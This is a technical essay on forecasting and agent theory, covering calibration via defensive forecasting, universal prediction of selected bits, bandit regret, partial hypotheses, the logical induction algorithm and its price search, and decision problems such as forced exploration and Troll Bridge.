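To get calibrated forecasts, we need a bettor who would grow rich if the forecasts were miscalibrated. Suppose she starts with capital of 1, divided equally among 100 accounts. With one account, she bets a fraction ε of its money on rain whenever the forecast is near 30 percent, and smoothly reduces the bet to zero as the forecast moves away from 30 percent. If it rains too often after such forecasts, this account grows exponentially. She uses the other accounts to bet against rain or to test forecasts near other values.

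The forecaster plays against the sum of all these bets, so her total capital never exceeds 1. No account can go below zero, so none can grow more than a hundredfold. By Vovk and colleagues' calculation, after n forecasts near 30 percent, the average of y − p on those days is at most

(ln 100)/(εn) + ε.

When n is 10,000 and ε is 0.02, this bound is 4.3 percentage points. The account that bets against rain gives the same bound in the other direction. Both bounds hold for any weather. With Dawid's weather, the forecasts approach 50 percent, and no continuous bet can exploit the difference between forecasts just below and just above 50 percent. Logical induction extends this method from one bettor to a market of traders.

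Calibration alone can be nearly useless. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecast of 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated. *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls this kind of failure a lack of resolution, because the forecasts don't distinguish odd days from even ones. Letting the bets depend on other information as well as on the price fixes this. A bettor who buys tickets only on odd days would force the forecaster to account for the alternation.

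### A correct rule for half of the bits

A low total loss can also hide a failure to learn a simple pattern. Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits follow no known rule, but they happen to be 1 for a long stretch. A Bayesian learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses:

- H1: even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- H2: odd bits are 1 with probability 0.99, and even bits are 0 with probability 0.6.

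During the stretch, every pair of bits is a 1 followed by a 0. H1 gives this pair a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and H2 gives it 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of H2 by 0.594/0.5, or 1.188. After 100 pairs, the odds are about 30 million to one.

After seeing 100 even bits, all of them 0, the learner gives the next one a probability of only 0.6 of being 0, down from 0.73 before the first even bit. If someone offers tickets for 0.70 that pay 1 when the next even bit is 0, the learner turns down every one and misses a certain profit of 0.30 each time.

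If the odd bits then change to 0, each pair favours H1 by a factor of 83, and four pairs are enough to put H1 ahead again. But H2 wins in the long run whenever more than about 96 percent of the odd bits are 1. Its loss is 0.68 nats lower than H1's on each odd bit that is 1, and only 0.51 nats higher on each even bit. The mixture bound doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the total loss over both kinds of bit.

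A third hypothesis that took its even bits from H1 and its odd bits from H2 would solve the problem. It would gain on H2 by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, with every pair of bits.

Another solution is to let a hypothesis make no prediction in some rounds, an idea that Yoav Freund and colleagues developed in 1997. We can add the rule "even bits are 0", which makes no prediction on odd bits, to the list and give the three hypotheses equal weight. On odd bits, the learner predicts with H1 and H2 only and leaves the rule's weight unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as if the rule had made the learner's own prediction on those bits, so the mixture bound applies to the rule and the losses on odd bits cancel. Since the rule is never wrong on even bits, the learner's total loss on even bits is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, however long the sequence runs.

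Defensive forecasting can learn the rule too. Suppose the bettor puts 1/100 of her capital in an account and bets half of its balance on 0 before every even bit. The account can't grow more than a hundredfold, so the forecaster's probabilities of a 1 on even bits add up to at most about 11 over the whole sequence.

### The same test for a universal predictor

These solutions all require someone to think of the even-bit rule and put it on the list. Solomonoff's universal predictor already has every computable hypothesis on its list, but its usual guarantee requires the whole sequence to come from a computable distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the odd bits are arbitrary.

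Hutter asked in 2004 whether the predictor would still learn the even bits, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered the question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). In their example, each even bit copies the odd bit before it, a pattern they say any child would notice. They also have classification in mind, where there may be no computable distribution behind the images even if a simple rule connects each image to its label.

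The answer depends on whether the universal semimeasure M is normalised, which usually makes no difference. M leaves some probability for the sequence ending, and normalising removes this by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns the pattern. Their result applies to any program that reads the bits so far, always halts, and either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the program makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all of them are correct, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit at those positions tends to one, whatever the other bits are.

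The proof bounds the weight of the programs that follow the pattern up to some point and then break it. The first violation marks where the output string ends, so these programs together have at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print the same string and halt. The halting programs' share of M's total weight goes to zero as the sequence grows.

The result fails without normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence with the copying pattern on which M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to one, because M repeatedly assigns substantial probability to the sequence being about to end. They note that M is still usable for prediction, since the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant.

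The learner with H1 and H2 therefore fails because its list is too short, and a Bayesian mixture over a rich enough class wouldn't have this problem. But the theorem is of limited help to a real agent, which can't compute either version of M. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and covers only rules that are never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether, for example, the predictor would learn that even bits are 0 with probability 0.9 when the odd bits are arbitrary.

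### Learning from one's own actions

An agent that acts usually sees only what follows from the action it took. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several arms in each round and sees only that arm's reward. With N unrelated arms, it has to try each one to learn anything about it. The best achievable regret over T rounds is then of order √(TN), compared with √(T ln N) if the agent saw every arm's reward. For a million arms and a million rounds, √(TN) is a million, which is as much as the agent could lose. The bound would be about 2,600 if it saw every reward.

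Unrelated arms are the hardest case. If N policies choose among the same K arms, each reward gives information about every policy that would have chosen that arm. Peter Auer and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √(TK ln N) for this setting in 2002. But Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point to impossibility results for infinite classes of policies. They add that computation can be an obstacle even in supervised learning, where some natural problems that are easy when the truth is in the class become intractable when it isn't.

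Learning is harder still when rewards depend on a series of actions. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) study how many interactions an agent needs to find a policy nearly as good as the best in a given class, without assuming that the class contains the best possible policy. In the worst case, no algorithm can find such a policy efficiently.

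A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. The agent makes 30 choices between two buttons, and exactly one of the 2^30 sequences opens the lock. Each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so the agent needs about half a billion attempts on average. In supervised learning, the amount of data needed would depend on the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which is only about 21 here.

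Agnostic guarantees remain attractive because they assume little. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, observes that one can turn any class of environments into an equally large class of policies by taking the best policy for each environment, but the reverse isn't always possible. Efficient learning, however, requires adding assumptions about the environment or restricting the class of policies.

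Seeing every expert's loss wouldn't be enough if the environment reacts to the agent. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, and the agent uses the weighting rule with two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

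Defecting earns more in any given round, by 2 if the opponent cooperates and by 1 if not. The defecting expert therefore has the better record, and the agent eventually defects almost always and earns about 1 a round. Its regret is low by the usual definition, which compares its earnings with what defecting would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have moved differently, and the agent would have earned 3 a round. The agent can't learn this from the experts' records because they include only the opponent's responses to what the agent actually did.

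One could instead measure regret against the reward the agent would have received by following each policy from the beginning. No learner can keep this regret low in every environment. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, however the agent chooses its first action, it has at least an even chance of going to hell in one of the two worlds.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

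A partial hypothesis specifies some facts about the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent can then be compared with a different benchmark, the best policy someone could choose knowing only those facts.

Kosoy and Pathak define this benchmark for a repeated choice among arms. A hypothesis h assigns each arm x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. In every round, an adversary may use any distribution in the chosen arm's set. The definitions are:

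- v(x) is the lowest expected reward of arm x over the distributions in h(x).
- V is the highest v(x) of any arm.
- Regret after T rounds is T · V minus the agent's expected total reward.

If h is true, meaning the adversary always stays within h's sets, the agent's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than T. The agent doesn't know in advance which hypothesis in its class is true. If several are, the guarantee holds for each of them, and the one with the highest V gives the strongest guarantee. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every set contains a single distribution.

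In the bit example, the partial hypothesis "even bits are 0" is true whatever the odd bits are. For an agent that can buy the 0.70 tickets, V is 0.30 per even bit. The agent must earn nearly that much on average, whereas the Bayesian learner that favoured H2 earned nothing.

The same idea extends to environments with memory if the agent chooses among policies instead of arms. In the prisoner's dilemma, consider a hypothesis whose only constraint is that after the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates in the next round with probability at least 0.9. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that always cooperates has an expected reward of at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in every round after the first. No other policy has a better long-run worst case, because the opponent may defect after the agent does. An agent with low regret relative to this hypothesis would earn nearly 2.7 a round, while the weighting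 rule ended up with about 1. The hypothesis is true of tit-for-tat and of many opponents too complicated for the agent to simulate.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that this standard is easier to meet than competing with the best choice in hindsight. An agent that earns 2.7 a round meets the standard even if a cleverer policy would earn 4 against the real opponent. The guarantee still requires a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be much less detailed than the one a Bayesian learner needs. A hypothesis that places no constraints on the opponent is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure against any opponent, which is 1 a round in this game.

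## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

An agent like Emmy, who can't work out everything that follows from her beliefs, needs probabilities for the consequences she hasn't derived yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for assigning them. It treats each probability as a price and extends defensive forecasting from a single bettor to every bettor whose strategy a computer can write down quickly.

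### Sentences nobody has proved yet

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Logicians count "A implies B" as true whenever B is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, while anyone who hasn't computed it would sensibly give it a probability of about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to I. J. Good in 1950.

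The problem affects every probability assignment that obeys the usual laws. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that such an assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence that follows from the axioms. It can express uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and the axioms determine every digit of π.

We could drop the requirement until somebody finds a proof, but we would need another rule until then. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an unfinished companion to the 2016 paper, describes the simplest rule. It searches through all possible proofs and gives proved sentences probability 1, refuted ones 0, and everything else 1/2. A computer can follow this rule, but the results are useless. It would give 1/2 to each of the ten possible values of the digit, even though exactly one is right.

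The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win for certain. Someone who sells bets on the digit at 0.10 will lose 0.90 per bet to a bookie who has computed it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow the reasoner to lose some money to any given bettor, as long as the losses don't grow without limit while the bettor's own risk stays limited.

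### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

A deductive process is a program that produces a growing list of established sentences. On day n the list is a finite set D(n), and sentences are never removed. In the standard example, D(n) contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition allows any computable growing list, so the sentences could also report sensor readings. According to Arbital, the logical inductor receives the theorem prover's output but can't choose which sentences the prover works on.

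Each day, the market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Traders can buy and sell at the same price, so the price also serves as the market's probability for the sentence. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so a computer can write down the whole set of prices.

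Many sentences will stay unproved for a long time, and some forever, so shares need to be valued in the meantime. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D(n) true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can't make both "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" and its negation true. But it can make the digit both a 7 and an 8 until D(n) contains something that rules this out, because neither of those sentences is the negation of the other.

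This standard is deliberately weak because the reasoner doesn't know all the consequences of the axioms, so it can't check whether a world is fully consistent with them. It can, however, use a truth table to check whether a world obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" on a finite set of sentences.

### What a trader can do

For each day, a trader supplies a strategy, which is a formula for the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers meaning sales. The formula can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. If the trader buys s shares of a sentence at price p, it gains s(1 − p) in worlds where the sentence is true and loses sp in worlds where the sentence is false.

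One simple strategy compares a sentence with its double negation. If the sentence's price is lower by d, the trader buys d shares of the sentence and sells d shares of the double negation. With prices of 0.40 and 0.50, the trader pays 0.04 for a tenth of a share of the sentence and receives 0.05 for a tenth of a share of the double negation. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 0.01.

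Formulas may combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum, and 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Every such formula is continuous, so a tiny change in prices changes the order only slightly.

A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n³. The computing time allowed therefore grows each day. The framework does not depend on this particular kind of limit. A limit of n² steps would admit fewer traders and yield what Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" inductors, with better running times.

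### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's plausible net worths on day n are the values of its cash and shares in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values over all days has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears on the list on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is the 4.50 it has spent by day 9, when its shares are still worthless in some plausible world. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world. The trader's net worth is 5 on that day and grows by 0.50 every day after, so it exploits the market.

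If the list never settles the sentence, the same purchases don't count as exploitation. The trader grows rich in one plausible world, but its losses grow just as fast in another, so its net worth has no lower bound. Requiring a lower bound also excludes a trader who buys 10 shares cheaply and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Every round makes money, but the amount at risk before the shares are sold grows from one round to the next.

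A trader can exploit a market even if none of the sentences it buys is ever proved. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two sentences is true but never settles which. A trader who buys 10 shares of each, at 0.20 and 0.30, pays 5 for holdings worth at least 10 in every remaining world. If those prices persist, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion for a deductive process, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Yuan calls this a weak "no Dutch book" condition because it allows a bookie to win a limited amount, or to win an unlimited amount by risking an unlimited amount. No single limit applies to what all traders can win.

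Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from this kind of reasoning. They design their algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it. They then prove that ten others follow.

The intuition behind such results is that any efficient method of spotting patterns in mathematics can also make money from a market that misses those patterns. In the discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield argued that mathematicians' confidence in a conjecture often comes from analogies between fields, and doubted that the paper explained much about this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, presumably a polynomial-time program can use it to trade. The market's prices would eventually have to be at least as accurate as those guesses.

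Another participant, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies can be written as matching lists of sentences, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. His reply about mental procedures works without such lists, but only if the leaps end in explicit predictions. It also doesn't explain how mathematicians find analogies.

### A sentence about its own price

A program computes the market's prices, so arithmetic can express statements about them. A technique due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50."

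Without the continuity requirement, such sentences would make the criterion impossible to meet. Consider a trader who buys one share on day n if the price is below 0.50 and sells one share otherwise. If the price is 0.49, the sentence is true and the trader gains 0.51. If the price is 0.50, the sentence is false and the trader gains 0.50. The trader gains at least 0.50 at any price. It could limit its risk by waiting for the list to settle each sentence before betting on the next, and it would then exploit any market. Dawid's weather, where it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent, defeats deterministic forecasters in the same way.

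A continuous trader can approximate this strategy. It could buy a full share at any price up to 0.49, sell a full share at any price from 0.51, and change its order smoothly in between. But it then makes no trade at 0.50, and the market can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. For each strategy, a small enough shift in prices barely changes the order.

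### A market with two traders

A simplified market with one sentence and two traders shows how trading produces a probability. Trader A thinks the sentence has a probability of 0.8 and has a wealth of 2. Trader B puts the probability at 0.5 and has a wealth of 1. Each demands shares in proportion to its wealth and to the gap between its estimate and the price p:

A demands 2(0.8 − p)
B demands 1(0.5 − p)

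The demands add up to 2.1 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price A buys 0.2 shares and B sells 0.2. The price is the average of the two estimates, weighted by wealth.

If the sentence proves true, A gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and B loses 0.06. Their wealth is now 2.06 and 0.94. For another sentence about which they have the same two opinions, the price at which demand cancels is

(2.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.706.

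If the first sentence had proved false, A would have lost 0.14 and the next price would have been 0.686.

A trader's share of the total wealth corresponds to a hypothesis's weight. A Bayesian who gave A's opinion a weight of 2/3 and B's 1/3 would also start at 0.7, but would move to 0.729 after one true sentence. The market moves less because A and B stake little of their wealth. If each traded to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, they would exchange about 0.95 shares instead of 0.2, and the next price would be exactly the Bayesian's 0.729.

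Logical induction differs from Bayesian learning in that a trader needn't make predictions about everything. Suppose the market also sells shares in the sentence's negation, and another trader, whose demand is 0.4 − q, holds their price q at 0.40. The two prices now add up to 1.10, although exactly one of the two shares will pay 1. Trader C makes no prediction about whether the sentence is true. It sells 3(p + q − 1) shares of each, because the prices should add up to 1. Demand now cancels at prices of 0.68 for the sentence and 0.34 for its negation, which add up to 1.02. C sells 0.06 shares of each and gains 0.0012 whether the sentence is true or false. If C traded ten times as heavily, the prices would add up to about 1.002.

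Like the rule "even bits are 0", C can correct one kind of mistake without supplying a complete description of the world.

The real algorithm differs from this small market in several ways. It sets prices for many sentences at once. It also has to value holdings in sentences that the list may never settle, so it can't rely on paying the winners. Each trader has a limit on its losses and a fixed weight that doesn't change as it wins or loses, so it bets more after a success only if its own formulas include that rule.

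### From all traders to one

The algorithm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no general method can tell whether a given program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid having to check this by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains only efficiently computable traders and includes every one of them at least once.

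Many of these traders would lose money without limit, and their losses could offset the gains of the good ones. The algorithm therefore makes a version of each trader for every whole-number budget b. It scales down each trade, if necessary, so that that version's total loss can't exceed b in any plausible world.

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of 1 has paid 0.60 for a share in an unsettled sentence. In a world where that sentence is false, the trader has 0.40 left. It now wants two shares of another sentence at 0.50 each, and could lose 1 on them. The algorithm multiplies the order by 0.4, so the trader gets 0.8 shares and can lose at most its remaining 0.40. The factor depends on that day's prices, which the algorithm hasn't set yet, so the factor has to be a formula too. That formula needs only the operations traders may use, including the safe form of division.

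The original trader, without the budget, could now be down by 1.60. From the next day on, the algorithm therefore cancels all trades by the version with a budget of 1, even if both sentences later prove true. The version with a budget of 2 is unaffected. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, a limit to its possible losses, so the algorithm doesn't change its trades under any large enough budget.

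The last step adds all these versions into one combined trader. The k-th trader on the list joins on day k, and its version with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b):

combined trade on day n = Σ 2^(−k−b) · (trade of trader k with budget b)

The sum over all k and b has infinitely many terms, but only n traders have joined by day n. Versions of a trader whose budgets exceed everything it could have lost so far are identical, so the algorithm can add them up with the formula for a geometric series.

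The weights shrink quickly enough that the combined trader can never lose more than 2, even if every version loses its whole budget. Its plausible net worth is therefore at least

2^(−k−b) · (net worth of trader k with budget b) − 2.

Suppose the tenth trader exploits the market with a budget of 3. Its weight is 2^(−13), or 1/8192. Once that trader has won a million, the combined trader is ahead by at least 120, and both amounts keep growing. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too, and it is enough to build a market that the combined trader can't exploit.

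Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's essay, notes that the combined trader isn't efficiently computable. This isn't a problem, because the algorithm only needs it to be computable. But the weights used to combine the traders give a clever trader far down the list very little influence until it has won an enormous amount.

### Finding the prices

On day n, the algorithm has all earlier prices and the combined trader's formulas for that day. It has to choose prices at which the trader's resulting order can't make a significant profit.

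The argument from defensive forecasting is enough for a single sentence, but with many sentences the demand for each may depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm relies on L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The prices of m sentences form a point in an m-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from such a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself.

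Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the function

new price = old price + shares demanded,

where a result above 1 becomes 1 and a result below 0 becomes 0. Adding a number of shares to a price is an odd thing to do, as they admit, but it works. At a point that the function leaves in place, any sentence the combined trader still buys must have a price of 1, because otherwise its price would have risen. Any sentence it sells must have a price of 0. Buying at 1 and selling at 0 can't make a profit in any world.

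The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Repeating the adjustment doesn't necessarily work, even in the market of A and B. Starting from 0.6, where total demand is 0.3, the price goes to 0.9, then 0.3, then 1, then 0.1, and then keeps alternating between 1 and 0.1 without ever reaching 0.7.

The algorithm therefore searches by brute force through all finite lists of sentences with rational prices. For each list, it computes the combined trader's profit in every world. The profit depends only on the truth values of the traded sentences, so m sentences give at most 2^m cases. The algorithm accepts the first list for which the profit is at most 2^(−n) in every case. The ideal prices may be irrational, but the trader's formulas are continuous, so rational prices close enough to the ideal ones will pass.

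For A and B, the allowed profit on day 5 is 1/32 (about 0.031). A price of 0.68 leaves a demand of 0.06 shares, which could gain at most 0.019, so the price passes. By day 10 the allowance is below 0.001, so a price of 0.69 fails but 0.699 passes.

The combined trader gains at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, which adds up to no more than 1. Its net worth therefore has an upper bound, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so none does, and the algorithm meets the criterion. The proof doesn't require any trader to have a correct theory of mathematics.

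The price search doesn't use the list of proved sentences, because it checks the trader's profit in every world, not just the plausible ones. The list affects prices only through the traders. Since the deductive process is computable, a trader can run it and buy whatever it proves. Budgets also matter, because once a sentence is on the list, its buyers can't lose in any plausible world, while each version of a seller eventually exhausts its budget unless the price is already close to 1. Buyers then dominate the combined trader, and the price rises. In this algorithm, the prices of proved sentences only approach 1 over time, whereas Arbital describes such sentences as simply getting a probability of 1.

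### One deductive process or all of them

The criterion applies to one deductive process at a time. A designer who knows what that process will produce could therefore build the answers into the market, which would then satisfy the criterion without having learned them.

The crudest way to do this fails. Suppose the process lists "bit i is 1" on day 2i, for every i, and the market prices all these sentences at 1 from the start. On each day n, a trader sells one share of "bit n is 1" for 1. In a world where all the sentences are true, the trader breaks even. But on day 100 the list contains only the first 50 sentences, so in some plausible world the other 50 are false and the trader is ahead by 50. This possible gain grows without bound, and the trader can never lose. By the definition, the trader exploits the market, although every price is right and the trader will never earn anything.

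A market with a subtler form of foreknowledge built in still meets the criterion. The designer can add an extra trader to the combined trader, with a budget of 1,000 and a program that contains all of next year's additions to the list. The price search works as before. The only change to the proof is that the original combined trader might now gain as much as 1,001, at the extra trader's expense, but its gains still have a limit. The early prices could look remarkably accurate. In the market of A and B, if the extra trader demanded 100(1 − p) shares of a sentence that its program listed as true, the price would move from 0.70 to 0.991.

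Such a market is a logical inductor for the process its designer had in mind. If the list turned out differently, the extra trader might lose far more than 1,000, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

We can answer this objection by requiring a single procedure to satisfy the criterion for every deductive process, using on day n only what the process has listed so far. Two processes may be identical for the first 100 days and then differ on the next bit. The procedure has to give that bit the same price on day 100 in both cases, so it can't have the answer built in for both.

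Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that for any deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. Their construction also proves the stronger result that a single algorithm works for every deductive process, given the sentences it lists each day. The list of traders and the price search are the same for every process, and the budgets on day n depend only on the sentences the process has listed by that day.

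## Choosing actions with a logical inductor

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. An agent can use those prices to calculate the expected reward of each available action, then take the action with the highest expected reward. But the agent can keep choosing badly forever, even if no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, because no one observes the reward an untaken action would have produced.

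### Bets that don't count

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B every day. The market assigns a probability of 0.2 to "the agent takes A" and 0.06 to "the agent takes A and the reward is 10." The market's probability of a reward of 10 given A is therefore 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. If the only other possible reward from A is 0, the market's expected reward given A is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

A trader that disagrees can bet on this by using ordinary shares to build a conditional bet, which is void unless the agent takes A. It buys one share of "the agent takes A and the reward is 10" for 0.06 and 0.3 shares of "the agent doesn't take A" for 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so it pays 0.30 in total. If the agent takes A, the trader gets 1 for a reward of 10 and 0 for any other reward. If the agent takes B, the second holding pays 0.30, so the trader gets its money back.

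A always yields 10, but the market's estimate for it is 3. The market correctly estimates that B yields 5, so the agent takes B. A trader that predicts A's reward correctly can buy the conditional bet on A every morning, but the bet is always refunded because the agent never takes A, and the trader on the other side loses nothing. The market's estimate for A therefore stays at 3, and the agent keeps earning 5 a day when it could earn 10.

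*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out this kind of failure. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule it out. A designer can give a very large budget to one trader that bets that A pays little. This trader's bets about B are accurate and its bets about A are always void, so it keeps its money and can repeat the bets the next day.

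The problem gets worse as the agent keeps avoiding A and the market's probability of A falls. When that probability is 0.001, a contract that pays the reward if the agent takes A, and nothing otherwise, should cost 0.010 if the reward is 10. If it costs 0.003 instead, the price is off by only 0.007, but the agent divides it by 0.001 and calculates an expected reward of 3 instead of 10.

The rich trader's bias could be seen as the agent's preference for B rather than a mistake. On this view, an action is a self-fulfilling belief. Some mechanism carries out whatever the market expects the agent to do, so "the agent takes B" is true because its price is high. This description is coherent, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted the agent to earn 10. "The agent takes A" would also have come true if its price had been high, so accurate prices are compatible with either action.

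### Forced exploration

The standard fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. If it takes A on a random 1 percent of days, bets about A settle on those days, the traders who undervalue A lose money, and the market's estimate for A rises to 10. After that, the agent takes A except on the 1 percent of days when it tries B, which lowers its average payoff by 0.05 a day. The agent can also explore without randomness by taking any action whose market probability has fallen below 1 percent, which makes its behaviour hard for the market to predict.

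Exploration is much riskier when an action can do permanent damage. An agent that presses a destructive button with probability 1/1000 each day has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 days without pressing it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski prefers that the agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Ideally, a theorem would show that such an agent tries everything except what it thinks is too dangerous, but Demski leaves this as an open problem.

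Exploration can also mislead the agent if the environment responds to what the agent is likely to do. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 5, and each day the agent also gets a bonus of 100 times the market's probability that it will take B. (This is close to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards agents it expects to pass up a sure gain.) An agent that nearly always took B would get about 104 a day. But the bonus is already fixed when the agent acts, and the market can't predict which days are for exploring, so on any given day A gives 5 more than B. The agent learns to take A and gets about 11 a day. When it explores B it gets about 6, which seems to confirm that A is better.

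The same thing can happen in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. With the payoffs used earlier, both players earn 3 while they cooperate. When the agent explores by defecting, it surprises the opponent and earns 5, so it learns to defect. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both end up earning 1.

### Troll Bridge

Even if A's reward follows from facts the agent can prove, relying on proofs instead of exploration can fail. Suppose the market must give probability 1 to everything the agent has proved, including "if the agent takes A, the reward is 10." An agent that reasons about its own program may also prove that it won't take A. It can then prove "if the agent takes A, the reward is 0," because logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. To block these spurious proofs, designers add a chicken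 rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it gives probability zero. A consistent agent with this rule can't prove that it won't take A.

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where this safeguard backfires. An agent can cross a bridge for a reward of 10 or wade through a stream for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a reward of −10, only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. That should never happen unless the agent's axioms are inconsistent, so crossing looks like a good bet. Yet the agent can reason as follows:

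1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so it can only have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the reward is −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing really does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true," it can also prove S. Step 4 is a statement of this form, so the agent proves that crossing leads to −10, and it takes the stream. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and isn't weighing a small risk against a reward of 10.

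Refusing to cross is easier to defend in a simpler version, where the agent acts only on what it can prove and the troll blows up the bridge if arithmetic is inconsistent. A consistent system can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so the agent can't prove that crossing is safe. A reader made this connection to Gödel in the discussion of *pitfalls with proofs*, where the argument also comes up. An agent that uses probabilities, though, ought to be able to take a calculated risk.

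When the agent is a logical inductor that explores, the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski claims that such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. *Troll Bridge* omits the derivation, and I'd want to see it before relying on the claim. On any given day the market has processed only finitely many proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly. Andrew Critch proved a version for bounded reasoners in 2016, which makes the claim more plausible, but I'd still like to know what happens when a trader with most of the wealth bets that crossing is safe.

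Some readers thought the agent was right to refuse. One argued that an agent who crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that sacrificing her queen will force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Demski later conceded that this would be sensible if the player had some independent reason to think she was playing badly. The agent at the bridge has no such reason, because its belief that crossing would be a malfunction and its belief that crossing ends in disaster are supported only by each other.

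Another reader pointed out that the agent's inference would be correct for an observer who knows the program and sees it start to cross. That observer should expect an explosion, but the agent itself should ask only what crossing would cause. Demski agrees, though this leaves open where an agent should get its beliefs about what its actions would cause.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that the agent keep a separate estimate of what each action would cause. The estimate should end up equal to the conditional expectation in practice, but a proof about the action wouldn't automatically change it. In step 2, the agent might then have crossed because this estimate was still high. In that case, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the argument would fail.

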